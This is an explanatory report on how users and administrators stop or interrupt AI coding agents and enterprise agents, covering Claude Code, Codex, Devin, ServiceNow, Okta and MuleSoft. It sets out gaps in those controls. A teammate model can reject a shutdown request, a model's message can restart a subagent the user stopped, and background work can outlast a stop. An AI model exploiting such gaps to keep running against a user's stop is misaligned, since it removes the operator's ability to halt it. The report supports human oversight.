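Some terminals pass Ctrl+Enter on as a plain Enter, which adds the user's draft to the queue. Ctrl+X Ctrl+S sends the queue in any terminal, but it differs by only one letter from Ctrl+X Ctrl+K, which kills subagents.

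Queuing the message and then pressing Esc is the most dependable way to redirect the agent. The harness stops the tests without the model first having to identify which command "the tests" refers to. The model then follows the queued message.

The same behaviour causes trouble when the queue holds an unrelated request, because Esc sends that too. To avoid this, the user can press Up from the first line of the input box, which moves the queued messages back into the box. Esc then interrupts the turn without sending them.

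Queued shell commands are harder to withdraw than queued messages. Users can run a shell command by typing `!` before it, and if Claude is busy, the command waits until the turn ends. Pressing Up returns the command to the input box only when the box is empty and nothing else is queued. If the user has queued both `! git push` and a message, pressing Up retrieves only the message. Pressing Esc then would end the turn and let the push run. To withdraw the push, the user has to clear the input box and press Up again before pressing Esc.

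Since version 2.1.286, pressing Ctrl+Enter with a subagent's transcript open has moved to the background, where possible, any commands or other subagents that subagent is waiting for. If the subagent is writing a response, it finishes before reading the message, whereas Ctrl+Enter would interrupt the main agent.

A user who isn't sure what to stop can first ask with `/btw`. Claude answers from the conversation so far, without interrupting the turn or using tools. Since version 2.1.314, users can also ask about a subagent with `/btw` when its transcript is open. This could help them decide what to stop, although the work continues in the meantime.

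### Stopping one subagent or one command

Claude Code lists running subagents in a panel below the prompt. In November 2026, the user could stop a subagent by selecting its row and pressing `x`. According to Anthropic, if the row belonged to a fork whose transcript was open, pressing `x` typed the letter into the prompt instead of stopping the fork.

The `/tasks` command lists everything running in the background of the current session, including subagents, and lets the user check on or stop each item, according to Anthropic. A user could, for example, shut down a test server without stopping the agents.

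Ctrl+T opens Claude Code's "task list", which is Claude's to-do checklist but is easy to mistake for a list of running processes. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to "clear all tasks" to empty the checklist. A user who sends that message to stop running work may clear only the checklist.

Stopping a command does not always end the processes it started. A program launched with the Unix tools `setsid` or `timeout` can detach from its shell and keep running after the shell ends. Anthropic specifies that on macOS and Linux, Claude Code also stops detached processes when the user stops a task from `/tasks` or exits. It does not specify this for Esc or for Windows.

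Claude Code stops some background commands without any action from the user. It stops a command if its output exceeds 5 GB. On macOS and Linux, it also stops background tasks when memory runs critically low, provided the session has no active turn or subagent and has been idle for at least half an hour. Background commands in an ordinary local session have no time limit, so a forgotten test server could run for days. In unattended sessions, such as those in the cloud, Claude Code stops background commands when they reach a time limit.

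The main agent can continue and start new subagents after Ctrl+X Ctrl+K, so the shortcut has a narrower scope than "stop everything". Requiring a second press makes an accidental kill less likely, which is sensible when 20 subagents may each have an hour of unfinished work.

### Stopping a teammate in an agent team

Claude Code has an experimental feature called agent teams, in which a lead agent works with separate Claude Code instances called teammates. Teammates can message each other and take tasks from a shared list. The feature is off by default. Once it is on, a subagent that Claude names can launch as a teammate even if the user did not ask for a team, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* (October 2026).

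By default, teammates run inside the lead's terminal, where the user can select a teammate and press `x` to stop it. The user can also open a teammate's transcript and press Esc to interrupt its current turn, which leaves the teammate available for more work.

The user can also type "Ask the researcher teammate to shut down". The lead's model has to interpret the request and send a shutdown message to the right teammate. The teammate's model can then approve the shutdown or reject it with an explanation. Even if it approves, it finishes its current model request or tool call before shutting down. In auto mode, the classifier that checks actions also reviews the shutdown message and can block it.

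This route makes sense if the teammate has work to save. It is a poor choice in an emergency because stopping depends on two models and possibly a classifier, all of which pressing `x` bypasses.

If Claude messages a teammate that is no longer running in the lead's terminal, Claude Code restarts the teammate and restores any saved conversation. Anthropic lists no exception for teammates that the user stopped with `x`, so a stray message from the lead might undo the user's stop.

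Claude Code hides the rows of idle teammates 30 seconds after the whole panel goes idle, but the teammates keep running and can still receive messages. If each teammate has its own pane in the terminal program tmux, a tmux session can remain after Claude Code closes, and the user has to end it with a tmux command.

### Moving work to the background instead of stopping it

Claude Code lets users move work to the background without ending it. Ctrl+B moves the current command or subagent. Pressing the left arrow at an empty prompt, or typing `/background`, moves the whole session. A separate supervisor process then runs the session, which continues after the user closes the terminal.

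A user who says "stop" may mean this if the test suite is only blocking the conversation. It is the wrong control for someone worried about costs or damage, because the work continues and is easier to forget.

Moving a session can still end some of its work. According to Anthropic (November 2026), this depends on the type of work:

- Background shell commands and background subagents continue. A subagent moves only if everything it started can move as well.

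- A dynamic workflow, which is a job that uses many subagents, continues only if Claude launches it again. Any subagents that were still running start over and use their tokens a second time.

- A monitor, which watches a command's output for Claude, stops. So does a background subagent that owns one.

If some background work would stop, Claude Code first opens a dialog titled "Background this session?". The dialog lists the work that would end and the number of tasks that would continue, so the user doesn't have to know these rules to see the scope before confirming. None of the stop keys shows a list like this.

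Claude Code does not show the dialog for a shell command running in the foreground. It normally gives the command about ten seconds to finish before stopping it, or stops it sooner if the user presses the left arrow again. In the background session, Claude has no record that the command started, so it may run it again. Repeating a test suite only wastes time, but repeating a script that adds customer records to a database could add some of them twice. Pressing Ctrl+B before the switch keeps the command running and avoids the repeat.

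Claude Code keeps waiting for foreground subagents after the ten seconds are up, but pressing the left arrow a second time moves the session immediately and restarts those subagents from the beginning.

### Stopping a whole background session

Background sessions appear in the agent view, which users open by running `claude agents`. Each session has a single row that does not list its subagents or teammates separately, so users cannot stop a single subagent from this screen. Sessions open in other terminals do not appear until the user moves them to the background.

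Ctrl+X stops the selected session, and a second press within two seconds deletes it. Pressing Ctrl+X Ctrl+K, the subagent shortcut, a second time only confirms the stop, so someone used to that shortcut could delete a session by habit.

Deleting a background session can destroy work. The session usually edits files in its own worktree, a separate working copy of the repository. When the user deletes the session from the agent view, Claude Code also removes the worktree it created for the session, including any uncommitted changes. Anthropic says Claude Code instructs Claude to commit its changes before it finishes, but a session stopped halfway may not have done so. The conversation survives, and Claude Code does not delete a session whose worktree has unpushed commits. The shell command `claude rm` is safer because it keeps a worktree with uncommitted changes.

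Pressing Ctrl+X on a group heading, such as "Working", deletes every session in the group after the user confirms, except any that Claude Code won't delete. This is close to a stop-all across sessions, but the user may lose uncommitted work from each deleted session.

Users can also send `/stop` to a session from the agent view's reply box. Claude Code acts on it immediately if the reply is exactly `/stop`, much as OpenClaw matches whole messages. A reply of "Please stop" joins the session's queue instead. If the row is a plain shell command and not a Claude session, Claude Code passes `/stop` to the command as typed input, which a test runner, for example, would probably ignore.

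In September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*, a user could answer a permission request by typing a reply from the agent view. By November, such a reply joined the queue instead of answering the request. Typing "no, stop" would then have left the session waiting, while `/stop` would have ended the session.

The left arrow, Ctrl+Z, `/exit`, and pressing Ctrl+C or Ctrl+D twice all disconnect the terminal from a background session without stopping the agent. In a session that the user started directly in the terminal and never moved to the background, exiting, including with `/exit`, ends the work. Users can check the session type with `/status`.

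Some of a session's background work may also outlast a stop. When a session's process stops, the background commands and subagents that Claude started carry over to the session's next process, according to Anthropic. Monitors and shell commands started by a subagent end with the process. Anthropic does not say whether a stop with Ctrl+X follows the same rule. If it does, a server that the main agent started could outlast the stop, while one that subagent B started would end. Deleting the session stops all the work that carried over. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_BG_EXIT_HANDOFF` to `1` makes this work end with the process instead.

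Killing the session's process, as Summer Yue did with OpenClaw, might not stop the session permanently either. The supervisor restarts background sessions whose processes exit unexpectedly, except those that the user moved to the background, which it marks as stopped. A session started from the agent view could therefore restart.

Stopping the supervisor has not always worked, even when the stop command printed "stopped". If the same error returns, Anthropic advises users on macOS or Linux with a version older than 2.1.300 to update and try again. Even after the supervisor ends, sessions on those systems can continue for about a minute while they wait for a new supervisor.

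Putting the computer to sleep is the closest thing here to a pause. The sessions halt while it sleeps and resume when it wakes, although one that was in the middle of a response may need a restart. Shutting the computer down stops the sessions. Any that was working within the last 48 hours then appears as failed, and restarts from its saved conversation when the user opens it or replies.

### The controls applied to the standing example

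The table shows what each control does in the standing example, in an ordinary terminal session where A and B run in the background. The Ctrl+X Ctrl+K row is based on the May 2026 documentation.

| Action | Main agent | A and A1 | B | Test server | Changelog request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esc | Stops, then turns to the changelog | Presumably continue | Presumably continues | Presumably keeps running | Goes to the main agent at once |
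| Ctrl+X Ctrl+K, twice | Continues | A stops, A1 presumably too | Stops | Unclear | Goes to the main agent when its tool calls finish |
| `x` on A's row | Continues | A stops, A1 unclear | Continues | Keeps running | Goes to the main agent when its tool calls finish |
| Stop the server from `/tasks` | Continues | Continue | Continues | Stops | Goes to the main agent when its tool calls finish |
| Exit and let the work end | Stops | Stop | Stops | Stops | Presumably never sent |
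| Exit with "Move to background and exit" | Continues | Continue | Continues | Keeps running | Moves with the session |

It is unclear whether Ctrl+X Ctrl+K stops the server, because B, a background subagent, can leave a command running, and Anthropic mentions only subagents when describing the key. A user who needs the server's port can check `/tasks` afterwards to see whether it is still running.

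No single key stops everything and keeps the session open. The user would have to withdraw the changelog request with Up, press Esc to stop the main agent, press Ctrl+X Ctrl+K twice to stop the subagents, and end the server from `/tasks` if it is still there. If the user kills the subagents first, the main agent has time to start replacements. If the user presses only Esc, A's findings will later arrive as a notification, which could set the main agent working again.

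Exiting is simpler. If subagents are still running, Claude Code warns that their work will stop and offers to move the session to the background instead, which a user who wants everything to end can decline. Claude Code saves the conversation, so the user can resume it later and decide what to restart. Exiting is probably the best choice for someone frightened by what the agents are doing, unless the session is already a background session.

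### What the main agent is told after a stop

Anthropic's description of Esc does not specify whether Claude Code adds a note that the user interrupted the turn, or how such a note would describe the interruption's scope.

The documentation is more specific about subagents that the user stopped. If Claude messages one, Claude Code refuses the message, and Claude is told that the subagent was cancelled. According to Anthropic, this rule covers subagents stopped with `x` in `/tasks` or with a `stop_task` request from a program that uses Claude Code's developer kit. Anthropic does not mention Ctrl+X Ctrl+K here, so it is unclear whether the rule covers subagents killed that way.

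Claude gets more information when a background subagent fails because of an API error. Claude Code then sends Claude a message with the error's name and the subagent's last output, so Claude can use the partial work.

The refusal may also be brief. A stopped subagent's row stays in the panel for 30 seconds, during which the user can resume the subagent by typing into its transcript. Anthropic writes that "after that, a message from Claude can auto-resume it again". This could mean after the user resumes the subagent or after the row disappears. If it means after the row disappears, the user's stop would prevent Claude from restarting the subagent for only 30 seconds.

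## Codex and Devin: telling the main agent to stop a subagent, or cancelling it directly

In June 2026, OpenAI's documentation listed no key for stopping a single Codex subagent. According to OpenAI, users in the terminal could open a subagent's thread with `/agent` to inspect its work, or ask Codex to redirect or stop it. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, works more like Claude Code. In its command-line tool, according to Cognition (March 2026), the user selects a subagent in a panel and presses `x` to cancel it.

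The harness carries out the cancellation in both products. In Codex, the main agent's model decides which subagent to cancel, whereas in Devin the user does.

### Asking Codex to stop a subagent

*Codex Source Dive (III)*, Shi's undated reading of the public source code, describes the tools that Codex's agents use to manage each other. Each subagent has a path that shows which agent started it, and that agent chooses the last part of the path. In the running example, A's path might be `/root/library_research`, A1's `/root/library_research/docs` and B's `/root/test_runner`.

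If the user types "stop the research", four things have to happen:

1. The harness delivers the sentence to the main agent's model.
2. The model decides which subagent the user means. It can call `list_agents` to see the subagents in the session.
3. The model calls `interrupt_agent` and names the target.
4. The harness cancels that subagent's current turn.

The model is most likely to pick the wrong subagent at step 2. If the main agent told B to "research why the tests fail", "the research" could mean A or B.

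Nicknames can make it harder to tell the main agent which subagent to stop. In June, users could give a custom agent a pool of nicknames, so three copies of an agent called `reviewer` might appear as Atlas, Delta and Echo. The nicknames were only for display, so if the user typed "stop Delta", the model had to work out which reviewer the user meant. Shi lists the nickname among the details the harness records for each subagent, so the model may be able to look it up.

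At step 3, the model could choose the wrong tool. `send_message` only puts a message in the subagent's mailbox, and `followup_task` gives it more work. If the main agent uses either one to tell A "please stop", A's model also has to read the message and comply.

The message can also fail at step 1. According to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 0.168.0, from November 2026, fixed two cases in which a message might not reach a running turn: when the user sent it while Codex was saving the transcript at the end of the turn, and when the user had just switched back to a long-running chat.

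Even if all four steps succeed, A can start again. `interrupt_agent` cancels A's turn but keeps its thread, so the main agent can give A more work with `followup_task`, and might do so if it still needs the research to finish the edit. In September 2026, Codex by default recorded interruptions in the model's context, so if A restarts, its context should show that its last turn ended early.

Codex users could directly block a single action by a subagent. If a subagent needed permission to act, the request could appear while the user was viewing the main thread, labeled with the thread it came from. The user could reject the request or press `o` to open that thread first. Because the user responded to the request itself, Codex's model did not have to work out which subagent they meant.

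### Cancelling a subagent in Devin's panel

In Devin, the user presses Down from the input box to reach the subagent indicator, then Enter to open the panel. They move to A's row and press `x`, and the harness cancels A. Unlike in Codex, the user doesn't need to send a message, and the main agent's model doesn't have to choose a target or call a tool.

A user who isn't sure which row is A can press Enter to view a subagent's work, and can also press `x` there to cancel it. They could still cancel the wrong one if two subagents have similar names. Cognition lists no confirmation step for `x`, whereas Claude Code requires a second press of its key for killing all background subagents. A single press makes more sense in Devin because a mistake affects only one subagent's work.

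Esc is easier to get wrong. When the user is viewing a subagent, the first press returns to the list and the second closes the panel. Outside the panel, Esc cancels the running agent. Someone who opens subagent A's work and quickly presses Esc three times would probably stop the main agent and leave A running.

The panel is for background subagents. The user can press Ctrl+B to move a foreground subagent to the background and then cancel it from the panel. Pressing Esc would be quicker, but Cognition says only that it cancels "the agent", so it might stop the main agent too.

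Asking the main agent works better when the user doesn't know which subagent to stop, or wants something else done at the same time. A Codex user could type "stop whichever agent keeps opening the billing pages, but save its notes first". In Devin's panel, the user would have to look through the subagents to find the right one, and couldn't use `x` to ask for its notes to be saved.

### `turn/interrupt` and `turn/steer`

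Apps such as the Codex extension for the code editor VS Code control Codex through a programming interface. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* (April 2026) documents one call for cancelling a turn and another for adding instructions to it:

- `turn/interrupt` takes a thread ID and a turn ID, and asks the harness to cancel that turn. The turn then ends with the status `interrupted`.

- `turn/steer` adds a user message to the turn that is already running. The app has to supply the ID of the turn it expects to be active. The request fails if no turn is active or the ID doesn't match.

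A "stop" sent through `turn/steer` is still a typed stop, so the call can succeed while the agent carries on.

The ID check in `turn/steer` prevents an instruction from reaching the wrong turn. Suppose the user types "skip the slow ones" about a set of tests, but that turn ends and another starts running database updates before the message arrives. Without the check, the model might skip some of the updates. The check sends the app an error instead, so the app can ask the user what to do.

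A direct control can also stop the wrong work if the interrupt arrives late, even though no model has misunderstood the user. According to Releasebot, version 0.169.0, from November 2026, fixed a fault that let a delayed abort interrupt a later turn.

A developer could probably use `turn/interrupt` to build a button like Devin's, because each Codex subagent has its own thread. When agents interact, the interface reports the thread IDs of the sender, the receiver and any new thread. The app could save the subagent's thread ID, get its turn ID from a later notification, and pass both to `turn/interrupt` when the user presses the button. OpenAI does not specifically describe using the call for subagents.

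A developer building a button to stop every agent would have to request subagent threads separately, because the call that lists threads returns only conversations from the terminal and VS Code by default. Otherwise, the button could miss A, A1 and B.

Closing the app may not stop a working agent either if the server is still running, because the server keeps a thread loaded until no app is connected to the thread and it has been inactive for 30 minutes.

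### What continues after the main turn stops

In Codex, background commands keep running after the user interrupts the main turn. Until March 2026, pressing Esc or Ctrl+C ended them too. friel-openai (2026), in *Preserve background terminals on interrupt and rename cleanup command to /stop*, called this surprising for people running development servers and changed it. Vaughan (2026), in *Background Terminal*, also reports that the commands keep running after an interrupt, and says users can check on them with `/ps`.

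The same change renamed `/clean`, the Codex command that ends background commands, to `/stop`, although `/clean` still worked. OpenClaw's `/stop` does almost the opposite, stopping the agents but not commands deliberately run in the background. An OpenClaw user who typed `/stop` in Codex to stop an agent from deleting files might shut down a test server while the agent kept deleting them.

In May 2026, if a user typed a slash command during a task and pressed Tab, Codex queued the command for the next turn, according to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*. A user who queued `/stop` this way would have to wait for the current turn to end before the command ran.

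Codex's `/stop` ended all background commands. *Stop background terminal by*, a GitHub proposal for a separate version of Codex, would let users end just one by adding its ID. The proposal is not evidence that OpenAI adopted the idea.

It is less clear whether interrupting the main turn also stops its subagents. OpenAI describes `turn/interrupt` as cancelling one turn in one thread and does not say that the cancellation extends to subagents. Shi says that archiving or deleting a thread can apply to all the subagents below it, but does not say the same about interrupting a thread.

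Vaughan says in *Interrupt Hooks in Codex CLI v0.150.0* that when the user interrupts a main turn, its subagents "receive their own `SubagentStop` events". This could mean that the interrupt stops the subagents too. But Codex sends that event whenever a subagent's turn ends, so the subagents could also keep running and finish later on their own.

The subagents probably continue. Someone who urgently needs to stop them should check each thread with `/agent` after pressing Esc.

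### The `Interrupt` hook

A hook is a script or tool call that the harness runs when a particular event occurs. Before version 0.150.0, released on 26 August 2026, Codex ran no hook when a user interrupted a turn. Its `Stop` hook ran only when a turn finished normally.

*Codex CLI v0.150.0 & v0.151.0* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a new `Interrupt` hook. When the user interrupts the main agent, Codex saves the turn's transcript and then runs the hook. The hook can record what happened or clean up temporary files, but it cannot prevent the interrupt. It does not run when a subagent's turn is interrupted.

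Users could make Esc stop more with this hook, for example by adding a script that shuts down the test server whenever the user interrupts the main agent. But someone else using the same setup might not know about the script and could lose a server they still need. If the user stopped B instead, the script would not run and the server would stay up.

The restriction to the main agent's turns is less well documented than the hook itself. Vaughan cites OpenAI's release notes for the hook and code change 40511 for the restriction. Vaughan also reports that OpenAI's hook documentation did not yet list `Interrupt` on 27 August. A May 2026 version of that documentation includes `Stop` and `SubagentStop` among the hooks that run during a turn, but not `Interrupt`. This fits an August release but does not confirm the restriction.

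Vaughan's two posts also give different time limits for the hook. The August post gives a default of 600 seconds. The September post gives a default of one second and a maximum of three, and cites the code change. The shorter limit is more likely to be correct, because the user is waiting for Codex to respond after pressing Esc.

### "Stop the research but keep the tests running"

In the standing example, this request should stop A and A1, while B, the test server and the main agent's edit continue. With Codex's default settings in June 2026, A could not have started A1, so the example assumes the user has raised the nesting limit.

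| Action | Main agent | A and A1 | B | Test server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex: type the request, and the model interrupts only A | Continues | A stops, A1 presumably continues | Continues | Keeps running |
| Codex: type the request, and the model interrupts A and A1 | Continues | Stop | Continues | Keeps running |
| Codex: press Esc in the main thread | Stops | Presumably continue | Presumably continues | Keeps running |
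| Codex: type `/stop` in the main thread | Continues | Continue | Continues | Unclear |
| Codex: stop all subagents from the VS Code panel (September 2026) | Presumably continues | Stop | Stops | Unclear |
| Devin: select A and press `x` | Continues | A stops, A1 unclear | Continues | Presumably keeps running |

In Codex, "keep the tests running" suggests to the model that B should continue even if B's task also sounds like research. The request doesn't mention A1, but `list_agents` shows the subagents as a tree, so the model can see that A1 is working for A. The model then has to interrupt both A and A1.

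The typed request may also have to wait for a running command, and A and A1 continue to use tokens in the meantime.

In Devin, the user can cancel A straight away by pressing `x` on its row. This leaves B running, so the user doesn't have to ask for the tests to continue. Cognition does not specify whether cancelling A also stops A1, or whether A1 would have its own row in the panel. If A1 has its own row, the user can cancel it there.

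Codex's other controls don't do what the user asked. Esc stops the edit and probably leaves the research running. The VS Code panel stops the research but also stops B.

`/stop` stops background commands, so it leaves A and A1 running. It may not end the test server either, because the related call in Codex's programming interface stops only one thread's background commands, and B started the server in its own thread. The user might have to switch to B with `/agent` before typing `/stop`.

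### Changes since mid-2026

Codex has gained more direct stop controls, but mostly for groups of subagents or whole sessions. In June, the VS Code extension did not yet show subagents. By September, according to OpenAI, it had a panel where users could stop all running subagents or open one subagent's thread. Terminal users still had to ask Codex to stop a particular subagent.

ChatGPT Work, which runs subagents on OpenAI's servers, offered less control in September. Its web sidebar showed what the subagents were doing but had no button for stopping or redirecting an individual subagent.

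*The `codex agents` Dashboard* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a terminal screen that lists the user's main sessions and can stop any of them. A would not appear there because it is a subagent within a session. The highlights of OpenAI's release notes for versions 0.166.0 to 0.170.0 (29 October to 18 November) list no new control for stopping a single subagent.

Codex users may now need such a control more often. By September, Codex no longer needed an explicit request to start subagents if a project's instruction file called for them, so users might have to stop a subagent they did not know about.

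Cognition may also have changed Devin's controls since March 2026, the date of its list of shortcuts.

An update on 31 October gave the Codex desktop app something close to a pause. Users who reopened the app after quitting or a crash could choose between "Resume" and "Keep paused" for recently interrupted chats. From 10 November, the app resumed eligible chats automatically. It is unclear from the release notes whether users can still keep a chat paused, so someone who quits the app to stop an agent may find it working again when they reopen it.

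## Company platforms: cancelling one workflow, disabling an agent or stopping them all

Companies use platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and ServiceNow to build agents that handle IT requests or update customer records. Many of these agents start automatically when a trigger occurs, such as the arrival of an email, and there may be nobody watching the run. Stopping such an agent means ending the current run and also keeping the trigger from starting more.

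Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, surveyed 30 agent products, including 13 company platforms. They found a documented way to pause or stop the agent in 20 of the 30. They found none in four products that run autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM's watsonx Orchestrate and n8n. On some company platforms, which the paper does not name, the only option was to stop all agents or take the agent out of service by withdrawing its deployment.

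### Why "not documented" does not mean "absent"

Seven of the paper's authors filled in 45 fields for each product, one of which covered emergency stops. They used public documentation, websites, demos and papers, with a cutoff of 31 December 2025. Where they could, they also opened accounts and looked at the interface. They did not test how the agents behaved, so they did not check across the 30 products whether pressing Stop ended the work. The figure of 20 is a count of descriptions of stop controls, which may not work as described.

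The annotators used "None" when they confirmed that a feature was absent and "None found" when they found no public information about it. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but the companies made substantive comments on only four of the 30 products. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page warns that errors may remain.

n8n, a tool for building automated workflows, shows how a stop control can be missed. *Stopping long running executions in bulk and automate it!*, a post on n8n's user forum that was online by August 2025, describes stopping executions one by one in the interface. An execution is a single run of a workflow. The author found this impractical with many executions and shared a workflow that automatically stops any that have run for more than an hour. n8n users could therefore stop a single run months before the Index's cutoff.

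In *Cancel Running Workflow Execution via n8n API*, an undated thread on the same forum, a user complains that the interface can stop a running execution but the official API cannot. The API could delete an execution, but the user says this did not work while the execution was running. Another user suggests calling an address that ends in `/stop`.

The AI Agent Index's entry for IBM's *watsonx Orchestrate* is more tentative than the paper's summary. The annotator wrote that there "doesn't seem to be an option" to stop a running agent. By March 2026, IBM's *Cancel An Orchestrate Assistant Run* described an API call that cancels one run by its ID. IBM may have added the call after the cutoff, or the annotators may have missed it. The call's example reply contains only the IDs of the run and its thread, so a program that receives it must still check whether the run has ended.

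Some entries are hard to classify as having a documented stop or lacking one. In the AI Agent Index's *AI Agents* entry, which covers ServiceNow, the emergency stop field repeats the sentence in the monitoring field above it: "Agent shows some reasoning and data sources before providing answer". This looks like a copying mistake. The paper's text counts 20 products with a documented stop and four without, which leaves six unclassified, and ServiceNow may be one of them.

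### Cancelling one ServiceNow workflow or disabling the agent

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage internal requests, such as a new employee's request for a laptop. Each request is a record that an agentic workflow can work on.

Suppose a company's agent grants access to shared folders, and a configuration mistake makes it give new employees access to the payroll folder. Twelve requests are in progress, and another arrives every few minutes.

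In mid-2026, an employee handling one of these requests could cancel its workflow without an administrator's help. A side panel showed the workflows running on the record, and each workflow's card had a menu with a Cancel option. The scope was clear because each card belonged to one workflow on one record. Cancelling that workflow would leave the other 11 running, and the next request would start a new one.

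If Cancel did not work, an administrator could end the job running the agent from the platform's list of active transactions. Administrators could also filter the table of execution plans to show those in progress and cancel the ones that were stuck. Both methods required the administrator to recognise the right entry, but the relevant jobs had names such as "Update AIA agent messages", which would not show that the agent was granting access to the payroll folder.

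The administrator could set the agent's trigger to inactive, which would prevent triggered runs but still let people start the agent by hand. Switching the agent's Status toggle to Off would prevent all new runs, but the 12 already in progress would presumably continue.

The administrator in the example should therefore switch the agent off before cancelling the 12 workflows. Otherwise, new requests could start more runs while the administrator worked through the list.

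In *How Do You Abort/Stop a Running AI Agent*, a thread on ServiceNow's forum, a user asked how to end test runs that remained "In progress". One respondent pointed to an "End flow" button in the testing area and a script call that ends the agent's conversation. The respondent had the button in version 6.0.17 of the Now Assist AI Agents app and described it as "a big customer ask". The first user upgraded to that version and then to 6.0.23, but still could not find the button.

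### The AI Kill Switch: announced in May, listed by September

ServiceNow demonstrated an AI Kill Switch at its Knowledge conference in May 2026. The switch is part of AI Control Tower, ServiceNow's product for tracking a company's AI systems. Fortune (2026) reported that chief executive Bill McDermott presented it as a way to pause, redirect or stop any agent in the enterprise. Techzine, writing before the details were known, called the plan to reach systems outside ServiceNow's own platform "ambitious and technically very challenging".

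The feature was not ready for general use on 5 May, when The Letter Two (2026) reported that ServiceNow had scheduled the new Control Tower features for later. A June copy of ServiceNow's release notes lists "graduated containment for AI agents" among the product's functions. The phrase suggests several levels of restriction, but the list does not define them.

By September, the kill switch had shipped. ServiceNow's *AI Control Tower release notes* (2025), in a copy from 10 September 2026, list it as new in Patch 11 of the Zurich release. An administrator can use it to deactivate and reinstate agents on four platforms:

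- ServiceNow itself
- AWS Bedrock, Amazon's service for building with AI models
- AWS Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents
- Google Cloud's Vertex AI, with "limited support"

This is much narrower than "any agent". AI Control Tower can also discover AI systems on other platforms, including Microsoft's, Salesforce's and n8n, and list them in the company's inventory, but the entry for the kill switch does not include those three. A security team could therefore see a misbehaving Salesforce agent in Control Tower but have to stop it elsewhere.

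The release notes also describe deactivating and reinstating agents, but not the pausing and redirecting that McDermott mentioned. The entry does not specify whether deactivating an agent ends its current work. If deactivation works like the Status toggle, the 12 folder requests would continue. The entry also does not describe a way to stop a single task, so an administrator would probably still use the workflow's card to cancel one request.

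The kill switch can also revoke an agent's session tokens through Okta, which makes software for managing logins. A token is a temporary digital pass that a program presents to request data or changes from another system. Without a valid token, an agent could keep running but fail whenever it tried to open the folder system.

Okta's kill switch for agents is manual. An administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorization server, which together stop the agent from obtaining new tokens. The agent might still be able to use a token it already holds until that token expires, so revoking existing tokens matters in an emergency.

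### A second ServiceNow kill switch

ServiceNow uses the name "kill switch" for a different feature. *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026), updated on 4 June, describes software that checks for triggers firing repeatedly on the same records. Each firing starts a conversation that the customer pays for, so a badly written trigger can run up a bill without producing anything useful.

The feature works in three steps:

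1. The platform records every trigger that fires.
2. Once a day, a scheduled job checks whether a trigger has fired at least five times on each of at least 25 records within 24 hours.
3. If this happens on three consecutive days, the job can disable the trigger.

The feature's default setting, `warn_only`, leaves a faulty trigger running and sends one email a day to the people who created the trigger and its agents. An administrator has to change the setting to `enforce` for the feature to disable the trigger on the third day. At the default thresholds, the trigger will have started at least 5 × 25 × 3 = 375 conversations by then.

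Even in `enforce` mode, the documented action is to deactivate the trigger, which prevents new runs. ServiceNow does not mention ending conversations already under way. The feature helps reduce waste but would do very little in the payroll example, where each request might trigger the agent only once and the harm happens within minutes.

"Kill switch" can refer to two different controls, so an administrator who is told that it is on needs to know which one is meant. The Control Tower version is manual and covers a whole agent. The Now Assist version runs automatically, covers one trigger and might only send emails.

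### Microsoft and Salesforce

There is little public evidence about Microsoft's stop controls. The AI Agent Index's *Copilot Agents* entry, which covers agents built in Copilot Studio, records that the user can pause or stop the agent at any time. The annotators linked no source for this field, though they did for many others.

The entry does not specify who "the user" is. An employee chatting with an agent might have a stop button, but an agent that starts when an invoice arrives has no chat window and perhaps no user in that sense. The annotators noted that the more autonomous Copilot agents ask for little feedback while they work. The entry also does not specify whether stopping one conversation leaves the agent's other conversations running, though that is the likely reading if the employee presses the button in a chat.

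The AI Agent Index's *Agentforce* entry lists a weaker control in the same field for Salesforce's agent platform, where the user "can decline to approve agent actions". Declining an action prevents it but does not end the run, so the agent could try another way to reach the same result. The control also works only if the agent asks first.

MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, offers something closer to a stop control. Its undated documentation page *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes how an administrator can quarantine an agent. The agent's requests to its language model pass through a gateway called a model proxy, which blocks them when the administrator quarantines the agent.

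This halts running work indirectly, because the agent's harness no longer gets new tool calls from the model. A tool call the harness has already started could still finish. If the agent in the payroll example had just sent a command to share a folder with 50 people, the quarantine would probably come too late to stop that command but prevent the next one.

The quarantine requires several things to be in place beforehand:

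- The company has to run its own copy of MuleSoft's Omni Gateway, because the feature does not work on other gateways.

- An administrator has to add the Agent Kill Switch policy to every model proxy that the agent might use. An agent with access to a proxy without the policy could continue through that one.

- The agent has to present a verified identity, and the detection and blocking policies have to read it from the same field. Administrators can also enter agent names in a block list by hand, and the proxy compares them character by character. Typing "Billing-agent" would not block "billing-agent".

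Quarantining an agent requires permissions in MuleSoft's management software, including permission to edit gateways and manage alerts. MuleSoft's detection software can flag an agent for leaking personal data, for example, but a person must confirm the quarantine before it takes effect. This avoids stopping healthy agents by mistake, but an agent that misbehaves at night may keep running until someone reads the alert.

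MuleSoft describes a more flexible product, Agent Kill Switch, in an undated blog post announcing its general availability. According to the post, an administrator can stop a single request, one session, one agent instance or an entire tenant (a customer's or division's separate area of the platform). The administrator could then end one bad conversation without stopping the agent's other conversations.

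The documentation page describes controls only for individual agents. One button quarantines an agent and another restores its access to models, but the page lists no equivalent for a single request or session. Those narrower controls may exist elsewhere in the product, but a company should test them before relying on them.

The two pages also differ on what happens when the administrator lifts the quarantine. According to the blog post, the agent returns to its exact previous state, which would make the quarantine a true pause. The documentation says only that the agent can reach its models again. If the agent's harness timed out while the proxy was blocking it, the interrupted task might have to start over.

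The table compares the controls. The dates are those of the documentation, the forum posts or the Index's cutoff.

| Control | Who can use it | Running work | New work | Can it stop one task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow, Cancel on a workflow's card (mid-2026) | Employees working on the record | Stops | Continues | Yes |
| ServiceNow, Status toggle (mid-2026) | Administrators | Presumably continues | Stops | No |
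| ServiceNow, Control Tower kill switch (September 2026) | Not specified | Not specified | Stops | None documented |
| ServiceNow, Now Assist kill switch in `enforce` mode (June 2026) | Automatic | Presumably continues | Stops for that trigger | No |
| Microsoft, pause or stop (December 2025) | "User" | Stops or pauses | Not specified | Not specified |
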